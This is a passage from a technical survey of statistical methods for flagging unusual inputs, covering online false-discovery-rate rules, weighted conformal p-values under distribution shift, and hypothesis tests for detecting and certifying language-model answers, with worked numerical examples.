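The ensemble version, eg-BH, bases its decisions on several empirical p-values, and Ma and colleagues report that it outperforms g-BH when the calibration set is small. The benefit depends on where the p-values come from. Suppose a developer splits 500 calibration examples into five sets of 100 and averages the five p-values. An input more extreme than all 500 examples gets 1/101 from each set, so the average is 0.0099. Doubling the average keeps it valid under any dependence between the p-values and gives 0.0198. A single p-value from all 500 examples would be 1/501, or 0.002, so splitting the set makes the smallest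 possible p-value about ten times larger. Combining p-values from different scores is more promising, because each score can add information about the input.

### LOND, step by step

BH can't flag anything until the whole batch is available. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, Javanmard and Montanari (2015) designed two rules for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. They point out that a fixed significance level fails in a long stream if the number of true discoveries is bounded, because false discoveries keep accumulating and eventually outnumber the true ones.

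Their first rule is LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries". The user chooses non-negative numbers β_1, β_2, … that add up to α. If D(i − 1) is the number of flags before input i, LOND flags input i when

p_i ≤ β_i · (D(i − 1) + 1)

One possible choice is β_i = α/(i(i + 1)), which adds up to exactly α over an endless stream. At α = 0.10, five inputs might go as follows:

| Input | p-value | β_i | Earlier flags | Threshold | Decision |
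|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 | flag |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0167 | 1 | 0.0333 | flag |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 2 | 0.0250 | pass |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 2 | 0.0150 | flag |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0033 | 3 | 0.0133 | pass |

Without the credit for earlier flags, only the first input would be flagged. BH, applied to all five p-values at once, would flag every input except the third.

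The proof that LOND controls the FDR bounds how much each ordinary input can add to it. If input i is a false flag, the final number of flags is at least D(i − 1) + 1, so input i adds at most 1/(D(i − 1) + 1) to the share of flags that are false. The chance of flagging an ordinary input i is at most β_i·(D(i − 1) + 1). Multiplying the two bounds shows that each ordinary input i adds at most β_i to the FDR. The β_i sum to α, so the FDR is at most α.

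This proof assumes that, given the number of earlier flags, the probability of an ordinary input's p-value falling below its threshold is no greater than the threshold. Independent p-values satisfy this condition, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set don't. With 999 calibration examples, an ordinary input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the smallest possible p-value. If another ordinary input has already got it, the chance rises to 2 in 1,001, because the calibration set then probably lacks extreme examples.

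That violation is harmless, because LOND, like BH, still controls the FDR under this kind of positive dependence. So LOND controls the FDR with a fixed calibration set, provided that the ordinary inputs are independent of one another, which consecutive video frames are not.

### Dropping the condition on dependence

*An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) proposes g-LOND, a generalised version of LOND that controls the FDR under any dependence between the p-values. This would cover video frames, as long as each frame's p-value is valid on its own. Javanmard and Montanari had already proposed an adjustment of LOND for arbitrary dependence in 2015.

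One adjustment that works is dividing β_i by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The reasoning is the same as in the Magesh proof, except that the number of earlier flags plus one replaces the number of rejections. The divisor is 1.5 for the second input and about 7.5 for the thousandth.

The loss can be larger than the divisor alone would cause, because each missed flag also lowers later thresholds. In the example above, the second threshold falls from 0.0333 to 0.0222, so the second input passes. The fourth threshold then falls from 0.0150 to 0.0048, and the fourth input passes too, leaving one of the original three flags.

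Other methods for arbitrary dependence have also lost power. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant loss of power for e-LOND, which uses e-values, and attributes it to e-LOND's use of a decreasing sequence chosen in advance. The paper's own e-value method is meant to overcome this loss.

Ma and colleagues also prove that g-LOND's false positive rate tends to zero for a "generalized Gaussian-like" family. If they use the same convention as for g-BH, this again means that the share of missed OOD inputs tends to zero. A rule like LOND needs an even stronger assumption about the scores to achieve this, because its thresholds shrink. For example, if in-distribution and OOD scores are normally distributed with means three standard deviations apart, an OOD input has a 46% chance of detection at a threshold of 0.001 and a 10% chance at 0.00001.

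### Why a stream detector can fall silent

Shrinking thresholds cause another problem with conformal p-values. In the example with β_i = α/(i(i + 1)), suppose the calibration set has 999 examples and LOND flags none of the first nine inputs. The tenth threshold is 0.10/110, or about 0.0009, which is below the smallest possible p-value of 0.001. LOND therefore can't flag the tenth input, and because the thresholds keep shrinking until it flags something, it can't flag any later input either.

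Early flags only postpone this, because even if LOND has flagged every earlier input, the threshold for input i is at most i·β_i = 0.10/(i + 1), which drops below 0.001 at the hundredth input. A sequence that decreases more slowly delays the problem further, but i·β_i tends to zero for any decreasing sequence with a finite sum, so every fixed calibration set eventually becomes too small.

A team could instead divide the stream into days of, say, 1,000 inputs and spread the level evenly within each day. The first threshold would be 0.10/1,000 = 0.0001, which requires 9,999 calibration examples. The FDR limit would apply to each day separately.

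Javanmard and Montanari's second rule, LORD, returns to the start of the sequence after every flag. On the five p-values above, it would flag all but the third, as BH does. With 999 calibration examples, it still becomes unable to flag anything after nine passes in a row, but a long history does not by itself cause this. LORD controls the FDR for independent p-values. Javanmard and Montanari showed in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) that a broad class of such rules controls the FDR whenever the p-values of true null hypotheses are independent of all the others.

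Feedback received after a decision can also help. For example, a bank may learn days later whether a transaction was fraudulent. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, use such feedback to adjust the thresholds, whether it arrives immediately or after a delay.

### Comparisons with an ordinary threshold

Ma and colleagues report that g-BH did better than the traditional threshold on several OOD benchmarks, and that experiments also confirmed g-LOND was effective. But a decision rule can't improve the ranking of the inputs. With one score per input, plain BH flags the inputs with the highest scores, as a fixed cut-off does. Its advantage is that it chooses the cut-off to suit the batch. If it catches more OOD images in a batch than the fixed cut-off, its cut-off must be lower, so it flags at least as many ordinary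 images.

Benchmarks can make that choice look easier than it is, because they often contain a large share of OOD images. For example, if the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are in-distribution and the 26,032 SVHN test images are OOD, a detector that flags every image has a false share of only 28%.

A cut-off that adapts to the batch doesn't necessarily limit errors. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses Otsu's method, which splits each batch's scores at the point that minimizes the variance within the two groups. If a batch contains only ordinary inputs and their scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off falls at the mean. The method then flags half of the batch, whereas BH with conformal p-values would usually flag nothing.

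Unlike BH, LOND changes its threshold from one input to the next, which can waste power. In the earlier example of normal scores with a gap of 3, a detector with a fixed false alarm probability of 5% catches 91% of OOD inputs. If half of the inputs face a threshold of 0.001 and the other half 0.099, the average false alarm probability is still 5%, but the detector catches only 71%. This assumes that OOD inputs are equally common in both halves. If they come in bursts, LOND's threshold tends to be higher when they are common. Javanmard and Montanari note that their rules gain power when likely discoveries come first or arrive in batches.

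### One input in a hundred, or one in two

Whether to limit the FDR or the false alarm probability depends on the mix of inputs and on what happens after a flag. The table gives expected values for two rules on two streams of 10,000 inputs, using the same normal scores. The first rule has a fixed false alarm probability of 5%. The second is plain BH with a 10% FDR target, applied in large batches with plenty of calibration data.

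| OOD share | Rule | OOD inputs caught | Ordinary inputs flagged | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fixed, 5% | 91 of 100 | 495 | 84% |
| 1% | BH, 10% | 36 of 100 | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | Fixed, 5% | 4,562 of 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 50% | BH, 10% | 4,544 of 5,000 | 239 | 5% |

When half of the inputs are OOD, the two rules give almost the same results. When 1% are OOD, BH removes nearly all the false flags but misses 55 more OOD inputs.

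If people check every flag, the FDR is the natural target, because it measures how much of their work is wasted. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses BH to select documents for further investigation that a model may have been trained on.

A fixed false alarm probability makes more sense when each flag affects someone separately, for example by blocking a customer's payment. Under BH, an ordinary input is more than a hundred times as likely to get a flag in the 50% stream as in the 1% stream, simply because of the other inputs. A customer has no reason to accept that. (Plain BH does keep each ordinary input's false alarm probability at or below α, since it never flags an input with a p-value above α. Other FDR procedures need not.)

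A fixed false alarm probability is also better when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a flag only makes a robot slow down for a second, 495 unnecessary flags in 10,000 inputs may be acceptable if the rule catches 91 OOD inputs instead of 36. *Outlier Detection Under False Omission Rate Control* (2023) argues that in many cases the share of outliers among the inputs that pass should matter most. In the 1% stream, that share is 0.09% under the fixed rule and 0.64% under BH. In the 50% stream, it is between 8% and 9% under both, which could be unacceptable even though only one flag in twenty is false.

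*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that, during a long stretch without OOD inputs, a rule can meet its FDR limit on every batch even though every input it flags as OOD is ordinary. If the detector then learns from the flagged inputs, its collection of "OOD" examples fills up with ordinary ones.

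## When the reference data no longer match: weighted p-values

Every guarantee so far assumes that harmless new inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose a hospital calibrates its detector on images from one scanner and then replaces the scanner. The new images are slightly noisier, so ordinary scans get somewhat higher scores.

Suppose the scores of harmless scans from the old scanner are standard normal, so a 5% test flags scores above 1.645. If the new scanner raises these scores by half a standard deviation, the test flags a harmless scan whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 0.5 = 1.145. The false alarm probability therefore rises from 5% to 12.6%, and more calibration images from the old scanner would not reduce it.

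The distortion is larger for smaller p-values, where BH usually puts its cut-off. At a nominal level of 0.1%, the same shift multiplies the false alarm probability by almost five. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs with 100 OOD ones, BH caught 36 OOD inputs and wrongly flagged 4 ordinary ones. If the scores of ordinary inputs rise by 0.5 and OOD scores stay the same, BH catches 45 and wrongly flags 42, so nearly half of its flags are false.

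Small shifts may have little effect on the FDR. Hennhöfer and Preisach shifted their eight real datasets by sampling some kinds of input more often than others, then ran ordinary BH on them. When the old and new distributions overlapped by at least about 80%, the FDR was clearly above its target in only five of 360 configurations. But at 44% overlap, the median FDR was 24.8%, against a target of 10%.

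### Counting each example by its weight

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, correct for such a shift by giving every input x a weight w(x). The weight is the density of x among today's harmless inputs divided by its density among the old ones. An input that is three times as common today has a weight of 3. The weighted conformal p-value of a new input is

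p = (w(new input) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high) / (w(new input) + total weight of all calibration examples)

With equal weights this is the usual conformal p-value.

The weighted p-value is valid by a modified version of the usual rank argument. When the new input is pooled with the calibration examples, each member's chance of being the new input is proportional to its weight. The new input therefore has probability t of being among the top scorers that together hold a share t of the pool's weight.

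Suppose the hospital ran both scanners for a while before calibrating. Its calibration set has 900 images from the old scanner and 100 from the new one, matching their shares of scans at the time, but today each scanner produces half of the images. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for old-scanner images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for new-scanner images. Only their ratio matters, so we can use 1 and 9.

An image now arrives from the new scanner. Of the calibration images, 32 from the old scanner and 10 from the new one score at least as high. Without weights, p = 43/1001 = 0.043, and a 5% test flags the image. With weights,

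p = (9 + 32·1 + 10·9) / (9 + 900·1 + 100·9) = 131/1809 = 0.072

and the image passes.

The guarantee applies to today's mix of images as a whole, not to each scanner. If new-scanner scores are half a standard deviation higher than old-scanner scores, a weighted 5% test with plenty of data flags about 7.4% of harmless new-scanner images and 2.6% of harmless old-scanner ones. A hospital that wants 5% for both has to calibrate each scanner separately.

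### What uneven weights cost

When a few calibration examples carry much of the weight, the set behaves like a smaller one. A common measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the hospital, this is 1,800² / (900·1 + 100·81) = 360, so the thousand images are worth roughly 360 images from today's mix.

Weighting also makes the p-values coarser for inputs that the calibration set represents poorly. The new input's own weight is always in the numerator, so the smallest possible p-value for a new-scanner image is 9/1809, or about 0.005, which is five times the unweighted minimum, while an old-scanner image can get a p-value as low as 1/1801, or about 0.0006.

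Power also depends on where the heavily weighted examples lie on the score scale, which the effective size does not measure. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two kinds of shift that gave exactly the same weights, but the shifted feature influenced the score in only one of them. With 1,000 calibration examples and an overlap of 50%, power was 23.2% when the feature influenced the score and 16.8% when it did not. Collecting fresh calibration data, where possible, can raise power more than adding old examples. When the feature influenced the score, calibrating on 1,000 examples from today's distribution gave 55.9% power, while 5,000 weighted old examples gave only 45.4%.

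Sometimes new reference data are the only option. If a new scanner produces images that the old one never could, and the calibration set contains none of them, there is nothing to reweight. A large overlap between the old and new distributions can hide this problem. If 5% of today's harmless inputs are of a kind that never occurred before, the distributions may still overlap by 95%, but no weights exist for that 5%.

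### Why BH loses its guarantee

Without weights, p-values that share a calibration set are positively dependent, which is enough for BH. Weights can make them move in opposite directions.

Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 examples, of which 998 have weight 1 and two have weight 50. The two heavy examples have middling scores. Input A scores above them, and 50 light examples score at least as high as A. Input B scores below them, and 500 light examples score at least as high as B. Both inputs have weight 1. A different draw of the calibration set could have produced six heavy examples instead of two, with the extra four replacing low-scoring light ones.

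| | Two heavy examples | Six heavy examples |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of A | 51/1099 = 0.046 | 51/1295 = 0.039 |
| p-value of B | 601/1099 = 0.547 | 801/1295 = 0.619 |

The additional high-weight examples increase the denominator for both inputs but the numerator only for B, so A's p-value falls and B's rises. If all the weights were 1, the same replacement would leave A's p-value unchanged and raise B's slightly.

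Jin and Candès proved that weighted p-values are not always positively dependent. BH can control the FDR without positive dependence, so this result does not prove that BH fails for weighted p-values.

### The corrected procedure

To be safe, Jin and Candès replaced BH with weighted conformalized selection. For m new inputs and a target α, it works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted p-value p_j of each input j.
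2. For each j in turn, treat input j as one more calibration example and recompute the p-values of all the other inputs. In this step, the other inputs' own weights are left out.
3. Set input j's p-value to zero, run BH on the whole batch and let R_j be the number of flags.
4. Keep input j as a candidate if p_j ≤ α·R_j/m.
5. Draw one random number ξ between 0 and 1. Find the largest r for which at least r candidates have ξ·R_j ≤ r, and flag those candidates.

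Steps 2 to 4 resemble the conditional calibration that Liang and colleagues used for integrative p-values. The recomputed p-values depend only on the pool as a whole, so if input j is harmless, its position in the pool is independent of them. The procedure therefore does not require positive dependence. It keeps the FDR at or below α times the share of harmless inputs in the batch if the weights are correct and the inputs are independent.

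Step 5 is needed because the counts R_j can differ. Suppose three candidates have counts of 3, 3 and 5. The procedure flags all three if ξ is at most 0.6, two of them if ξ is between 0.6 and 0.67, and none if ξ is larger. If all three counts were 3, it would flag all three for any ξ.

In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with a 10% FDR target, this pruning reduced power from 32.4% to 16.5%. But the candidates had an estimated FDR of 11.5% before pruning, so without this step the FDR would have exceeded the target.

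Jin and Candès also tried plain BH on the weighted p-values. The FDR stayed within the target in all their experiments, and on a bank-marketing dataset the results differed from those of a version of their procedure on at most five of about 3,700 inputs. They proved that plain BH controls the FDR in the limit as the calibration set grows, if the weights are bounded, but left open whether it does so for a finite calibration set.

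### How far plain BH can overshoot

*Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) proves that weighted p-values do not guarantee a false discovery rate (FDR) at or below the target. It gives two counterexamples, computed in exact fractions. The larger one has 80 calibration examples, eight new units and a 10% target, and its FDR is 11.36%. It is an extreme case, with the largest weight 137 times the smallest.

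The example comes from a related task, selecting candidates (such as drug molecules) whose unknown outcome is likely to exceed a threshold. Several good candidates share one threshold and therefore one p-value, so BH selects either all of them or none. It tends to select them when the calibration set makes the bad candidates' p-values too small, and the extra selections raise the cut-off for the bad candidates too.

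Lim also proved a limit on the damage. Let B be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and suppose B is at most n, the number of calibration examples. With κ = B/n and x = B·m/(n·α),

FDR/α − 1 ≤ κ + 1.612·√((1 + κ)·x) + 2.7726·c·x, where c = 2 + (1 + κ)·α/3

The weights must be known exactly, and the new units must be independent of one another and of the calibration set. For B = 2, ten inputs, 10,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, x is 0.02 and the bound on the FDR is 13.4%. For the hospital, with B = 9, 1,000 calibration images and batches of 100, x is 9 and the bound is far above 100%. A slightly tighter version of the bound requires about 340,000 calibration images to guarantee an FDR of at most 13% for such batches.

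The true excess seems to be much smaller. Lim searched numerically for bad cases, optimising 909 configurations in an idealised model of large calibration sets. Whenever B/n was at most 0.1, the relative excess stayed below 0.17·√x. For the hospital, this rule of thumb gives an FDR of at most 15.1%. To aim for 10%, the hospital would run BH at the level α′ that solves

α′·(1 + 0.17·√(B·m/(n·α′))) = 0.10

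which is about 6%. The rule carries no guarantee, and Lim did not rerun the worst cases at lowered levels.

For OOD detection the risk is probably lower still. In a batch of a given size with no OOD inputs, the excess shrinks in proportion to B/n, faster than √(B/n). In the idealised model, adding OOD inputs does not bring back the square-root term once B/n is small enough. Plain BH therefore seems a reasonable choice when the weights are moderate and the calibration set is large, and errors in the weights are likely to matter more.

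### When the weights are estimates

Teams rarely know the weights, so they usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Jin and Candès bound how much errors in the weights can raise their procedure's FDR when the weights are fitted on separate data. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the FDR is at most about γ²·α in a large batch. Weights that are off by a factor of up to 1.2 can therefore raise a 10% limit to about 14.4%, and a factor of 2 can raise it to about 40%. The bound depends on the largest weight error anywhere, which a team cannot observe.

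Hennhöfer and Preisach tested estimated weights on their 24 combinations of dataset and detector. When the shift followed a single feature, logistic regression recovered the weights well and the median FDR was 5.7%, against a target of 10%. When the shift followed the product of two features, which logistic regression cannot represent, the FDR exceeded the target in 12 of the 24 combinations, and by a clear margin in seven of those. A random forest did better on the second shift but worse on the first, and nobody could have known which model to use without the true weights.

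Using 400 examples of each kind instead of 100 did not help the logistic regression with the second shift. Its weights were also misleadingly even, with an effective sample size about 20 times that of the true weights.

Capping the largest weights makes the p-values finer, but it also changes the distribution that the calibration set represents. In a simulation with a strong shift and known weights, a cap of 1 raised power from 1.7% to 87.5%, but the FDR rose to 74%, compared with a target of 10%.

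### Which changes are harmless?

Even with perfectly estimated weights, the user must decide on non-statistical grounds whether an input that looks new should be easier or harder to flag. AdaDetect makes such an input easier to flag, while weighting makes it harder by giving it a large weight.

Suppose one in a thousand calibration scans shows a bright ring, and today one in twenty does. The ring may be an artefact of the new scanner or a sign of disease. If the weights account for this increase, a scan with the ring has a weight of 50, and its p-value can't fall below about 0.048 with 1,000 calibration scans. Without weights, it could be as low as 0.001. Choosing between these p-values requires finding out what the ring is, which no amount of unlabelled data can show, because the pixels and the frequencies are the same under both explanations.

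In Jin and Candès's examples, the user makes this choice by naming the features that may change. A bank might include more women in its reference set of normal transactions to balance it. The bank knows the weights exactly because it chose the sampling rates. More generally, the user can let some features shift freely and test only whether the rest of the input still relates to them as before.

The hospital could let the weights depend on scanner model and patient age but not on the image itself. An older group of patients would then cause no extra alarms, but a new kind of lesion could still cause one. A harmless software update could also cause one if it changed the images but not the scanner's model name. Weights that depended on the whole image would prevent alarms from the update, but also from the lesion if it became common enough.

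### OOD examples in the calibration set

The calibration set may contain unnoticed OOD examples. Unlike calibration on training images, this usually makes false alarms rarer, because OOD examples tend to score high and so raise the cut-off. The higher cut-off also makes the detector miss more OOD inputs.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, six OOD sets and a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows averages over the six OOD sets, with power given relative to using the contaminated reference set unchanged.

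| Method | False alarms at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination | Relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Use the contaminated set | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remove every OOD example (ideal) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores by hand | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |

At 5% contamination, a clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the power. Deleting the highest scores without checking them is a bad way to clean the set, because it also removes ordinary images that happen to score high. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the 50 highest-scoring examples and remove only the OOD ones. Labelling 50 random examples and calibrating on the ordinary ones among them gave no power, because the smallest possible p-value was then about 0.02.

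Contamination raises the false alarm rate only if the OOD examples score unusually low. Even then, the theory shows that the effect is small. If 30 of 1,000 calibration examples are OOD and all score below the cut-off, a 1% test has a false alarm rate of about 1.03%, because the ten examples at or above the cut-off come from 970 in-distribution examples rather than 1,000.

Deliberate tampering is a more serious threat. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) show in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* that an adversary can break BH's control of the FDR.

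## Whether to trust a language model's answer: two opposite null hypotheses

The tests so far check whether an input resembles the reference data. Users of a language model usually worry instead about whether its answer is right, because even an ordinary question can get a wrong answer. Researchers call an answer that sounds confident but is false or meaningless a hallucination.

A hypothesis test for hallucinations can take as its null hypothesis either that the answer is good or that it is bad, and both versions exist. A 10% limit on false rejections means that the test flags at most 10% of good answers in the first version, and accepts at most 10% of bad answers in the second.

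### Four measures of disagreement

In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use the null hypothesis that the model answers the prompt correctly. They test it by combining four scores for each prompt with the Magesh procedure. The scores in the image experiments came mostly from a network's inner layers, which the owners of commercial language models don't expose. The four new scores need only 20 sampled answers to the same prompt, and some also need the probabilities the model assigned to those answers.

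- Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, where two answers belong together if each implies the other. If the groups have probabilities P_1, P_2 and so on, the score is −(P_1·log P_1 + P_2·log P_2 + …). It is 0 if all answers mean the same and 0.69 if there are two equally likely meanings.
- Alpha semantic entropy uses the same idea but forms the groups by a different, partly random method.
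- The spectral eigenvalue score allows for degrees of similarity. It treats the answers as points in a graph, with stronger links between more similar answers, and adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of a matrix that describes the graph (the normalised Laplacian). If the answers fall into k groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the sum is k. The score is therefore a soft count of different meanings.
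- Lexical similarity adds up the word overlap between pairs of answers. Overlap is high when the answers agree, so the test has to reverse its sign.

All four scores measure how much the answers disagree, so the test can only catch answers that change when someone repeats the question. If a model has learned a false fact and repeats it 20 times, the scores look the same as for a correct answer, and no way of combining them can expose the error.

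### Eighteen right answers out of twenty

The calibration set must contain only prompts that the model answers correctly. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli compare each of the 20 answers with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. An answer passes if it scores above 0.3, and a prompt counts as correctly answered if at least 18 of the 20 pass.

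This rule labels the prompt, not the answer a user sees. If a model gets a question right half of the time, the prompt counts as one that produces hallucinations, and the test detects it easily because the answers disagree. But half of the users would have received a correct answer, and for them the flag is a false alarm.

The rule also makes the detection task easier, because the labels seem to come from the same 20 answers as the scores. Answers that contradict each other can't all match the reference, so strong disagreement almost guarantees the label "hallucination".

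Results elsewhere suggest that the labelling rule matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 83% on CoQA (questions about given passages) and 92% on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports 70% on both datasets for the same score on a closely related model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The experiments differ in other ways too, so the labelling rule may explain only part of the gap. The second paper also tested perplexity, which needs only one answer and measures how improbable its words are according to the model's probabilities. Perplexity did about as well as semantic entropy, with 69% on CoQA and 73% on TriviaQA.

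### Detection on four models

The table shows the share of hallucinating prompts that each method caught at a false alarm rate of 10%. The combined test used 1,000 calibration prompts.

| Dataset | Model | Spectral eigenvalue | Semantic entropy | Alpha semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 68.1% | 56.7% | 71.3% | 66.2% | 71.0% |
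| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.5% | 56.3% | 40.0% | 57.2% |
| CoQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 50.5% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| CoQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 65.4% | 54.5% | 69.2% | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B | 85.3% | 80.8% | 85.4% | 29.6% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 84.8% | 75.9% | 77.8% | 45.0% | 81.7% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 80.8% | 86.6% | 57.3% | 88.0% |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 89.5% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 45.2% | 90.9% |

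The combined test came first in three cases, all on TriviaQA. On CoQA, a single score always did better. On Mistral-7B, for example, the spectral eigenvalue detected 61.10% and the combined test detected 57.21%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli stress the combined test's consistency. It does much better than the worst single score but only slightly better than a sensible one. Averaged over the eight cases, it caught 76.1%, while the spectral eigenvalue and alpha semantic entropy each caught 75.4%. It was never more than 4.4 percentage points behind the best score, whereas each of those two trailed by more than 7 in its worst case.

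The case for combining scores is weaker here than with images, where nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like. To find prompts that the model answers correctly, the developers have to label its answers as correct or hallucinated, so they also find prompts that make it hallucinate. They can then check which score works best on those prompts.

Combining scores helps more when the prompts come from different datasets. Lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA. When the researchers merged the two datasets and calibrated on 3,000 prompts, the combined test beat the best single score by about three points on every model except Mistral-7B, where it was three points worse.

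On arithmetic and mathematics problems from the SVAMP and GSM8K datasets, the spectral eigenvalue did best in every case. It detected 92% to 97% of hallucinating prompts on two small models, compared with 86% to 93% for the combined test. Lexical similarity detected none. The researchers had reduced the answers to bare numbers, and more than 10% of the correctly answered prompts probably included at least one wrong number. If that many of them tie at the most extreme score, a test at the 10% level can't flag anything. Including lexical similarity still reduces the combined test's power somewhat, because a fourth score makes the thresholds for the other three stricter.

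Some of the mathematics results are based on very few prompts. In one GSM8K experiment, only 27 correctly answered prompts were left to measure the false alarm rate, so the closest measurable rates to 10% were 7.4% and 11.1%.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has about 16 billion parameters. The detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these scores would work on the strongest models of 2026, which make fewer mistakes on such questions. Their remaining mistakes may also be more consistent, and so harder for these scores to detect. Newer work still tests older models. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, published in May 2026, tests GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, among other models.

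The test is also slow. Sampling 20 answers and computing the scores for one model and dataset took about three days, or roughly half a minute per question.

### The guarantee as used

The Magesh guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, but only with particular thresholds and a large enough calibration set. The main experiments met neither condition.

For four scores, α = 0.1 and a safety margin of ε = 1, the theorem's thresholds run from 0.006 for the smallest p-value to 0.024 for the largest. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli chose the common factor in the thresholds empirically, so that the measured false alarm rate was 10%. This gives a fair comparison with the single scores, whose cut-offs they set the same way. But the theorem's thresholds would keep the average false alarm rate to at most 5%, and the test would catch fewer hallucinations than the table shows.

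They also acknowledge that 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee. A new calculation from their published condition puts the smallest allowed δ at about 0.32 when ε = 1, so the guarantee could fail for nearly a third of calibration sets. With 5,000 prompts, this minimum drops to about 0.0001.

The researchers ran an experiment with 5,000 calibration prompts, taken from the datasets' training questions, to satisfy the theorem. Compared with 1,000 prompts, detection on CoQA rose by one to four percentage points, and results on TriviaQA hardly changed. These figures again refer to a false alarm rate of 10%, so they don't show what the test detects with the guaranteed thresholds.

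In the experiment with merged datasets, they also tested prompts from each dataset separately and concluded that calibration data from another distribution does not harm detection and sometimes improves it. But a limit on false alarms would hold for the mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA prompts, not necessarily for either dataset alone, just as a hospital that pools data from two scanners gets no guarantee for each scanner.

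### Starting from the assumption that the answer is bad

In many uses, trusting a bad answer does far more harm than flagging a good one. The opposite null hypothesis, which comes from work on shortlisting, suits these uses better.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) considers a company that wants to pick promising drug molecules or job applicants from a large pool before it knows how good they are. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that the unknown outcome is at or below some threshold. The company shortlists a candidate when it rejects that candidate's null hypothesis.

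This hypothesis is unusual because it concerns a random outcome that nobody has observed yet, so whether it is true is itself random. The method has to predict the outcome from similar candidates whose outcomes are known. In the Bates procedure, by contrast, the test has access to the whole input, which either comes from the reference distribution or does not.

Ordinary error rates can be very misleading in this setting. Jin and Candès took a dataset of molecules, 3% of which were active against an HIV target, and applied a standard conformal method that is wrong about at most 10% of all molecules. About 80% of the molecules it selected as active were inactive. When the error limit was lowered to 1%, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive. A method's average error can stay low if it gives no definite answer for most molecules, even when most of the few it selects are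 wrong.

### Conformal Alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply this idea to the output of language models and other large pre-trained models. "Alignment" here means only that an output meets some criterion that the user has chosen, such as agreeing with an expert's answer. The method works in five steps:

1. Collect reference questions, let the model answer them and label each answer good or bad.
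2. Use part of these labelled answers to train a simple predictor, such as a logistic regression, which estimates how likely an answer is to be good.
3. Keep the other n labelled answers for calibration, and compute the predicted quality of each one and of each new answer.
4. Give each new answer the p-value p = (1 + number of bad calibration answers with at least the same predicted quality) / (n + 1).
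5. Apply BH to the p-values of the whole batch and certify the answers whose hypotheses it rejects.

A small p-value means that few bad answers look as good as this one. The numerator counts only bad calibration answers, but the denominator counts all calibration answers, good and bad, so the p-value estimates how often an answer is bad but still looks this good.

Its validity also takes a slightly different form:

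P(p ≤ t and the new answer is bad) ≤ t

The proof adapts the usual rank argument by giving every good answer, old or new, a score below those of all the bad answers. Each bad answer keeps its predicted quality as its score. If the new answer is bad, its p-value is its rank among all n + 1 scores, divided by n + 1. By exchangeability, the new answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is bad and has a rank of t·(n + 1) or better is at most t.

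Suppose there are 999 calibration answers, 199 of them bad, and a batch of 1,000 new answers. Suppose also that 59 of the bad calibration answers and 600 of the new answers have predicted quality at or above some cutoff. The p-value at that cutoff is (1 + 59)/1000 = 0.06. With a 10% target, the BH threshold for 600 rejections is 0.10 × 600/1000, which is also 0.06, so BH certifies at least these 600 answers. Judging from the calibration set, about 60 of them are bad, or 10%.

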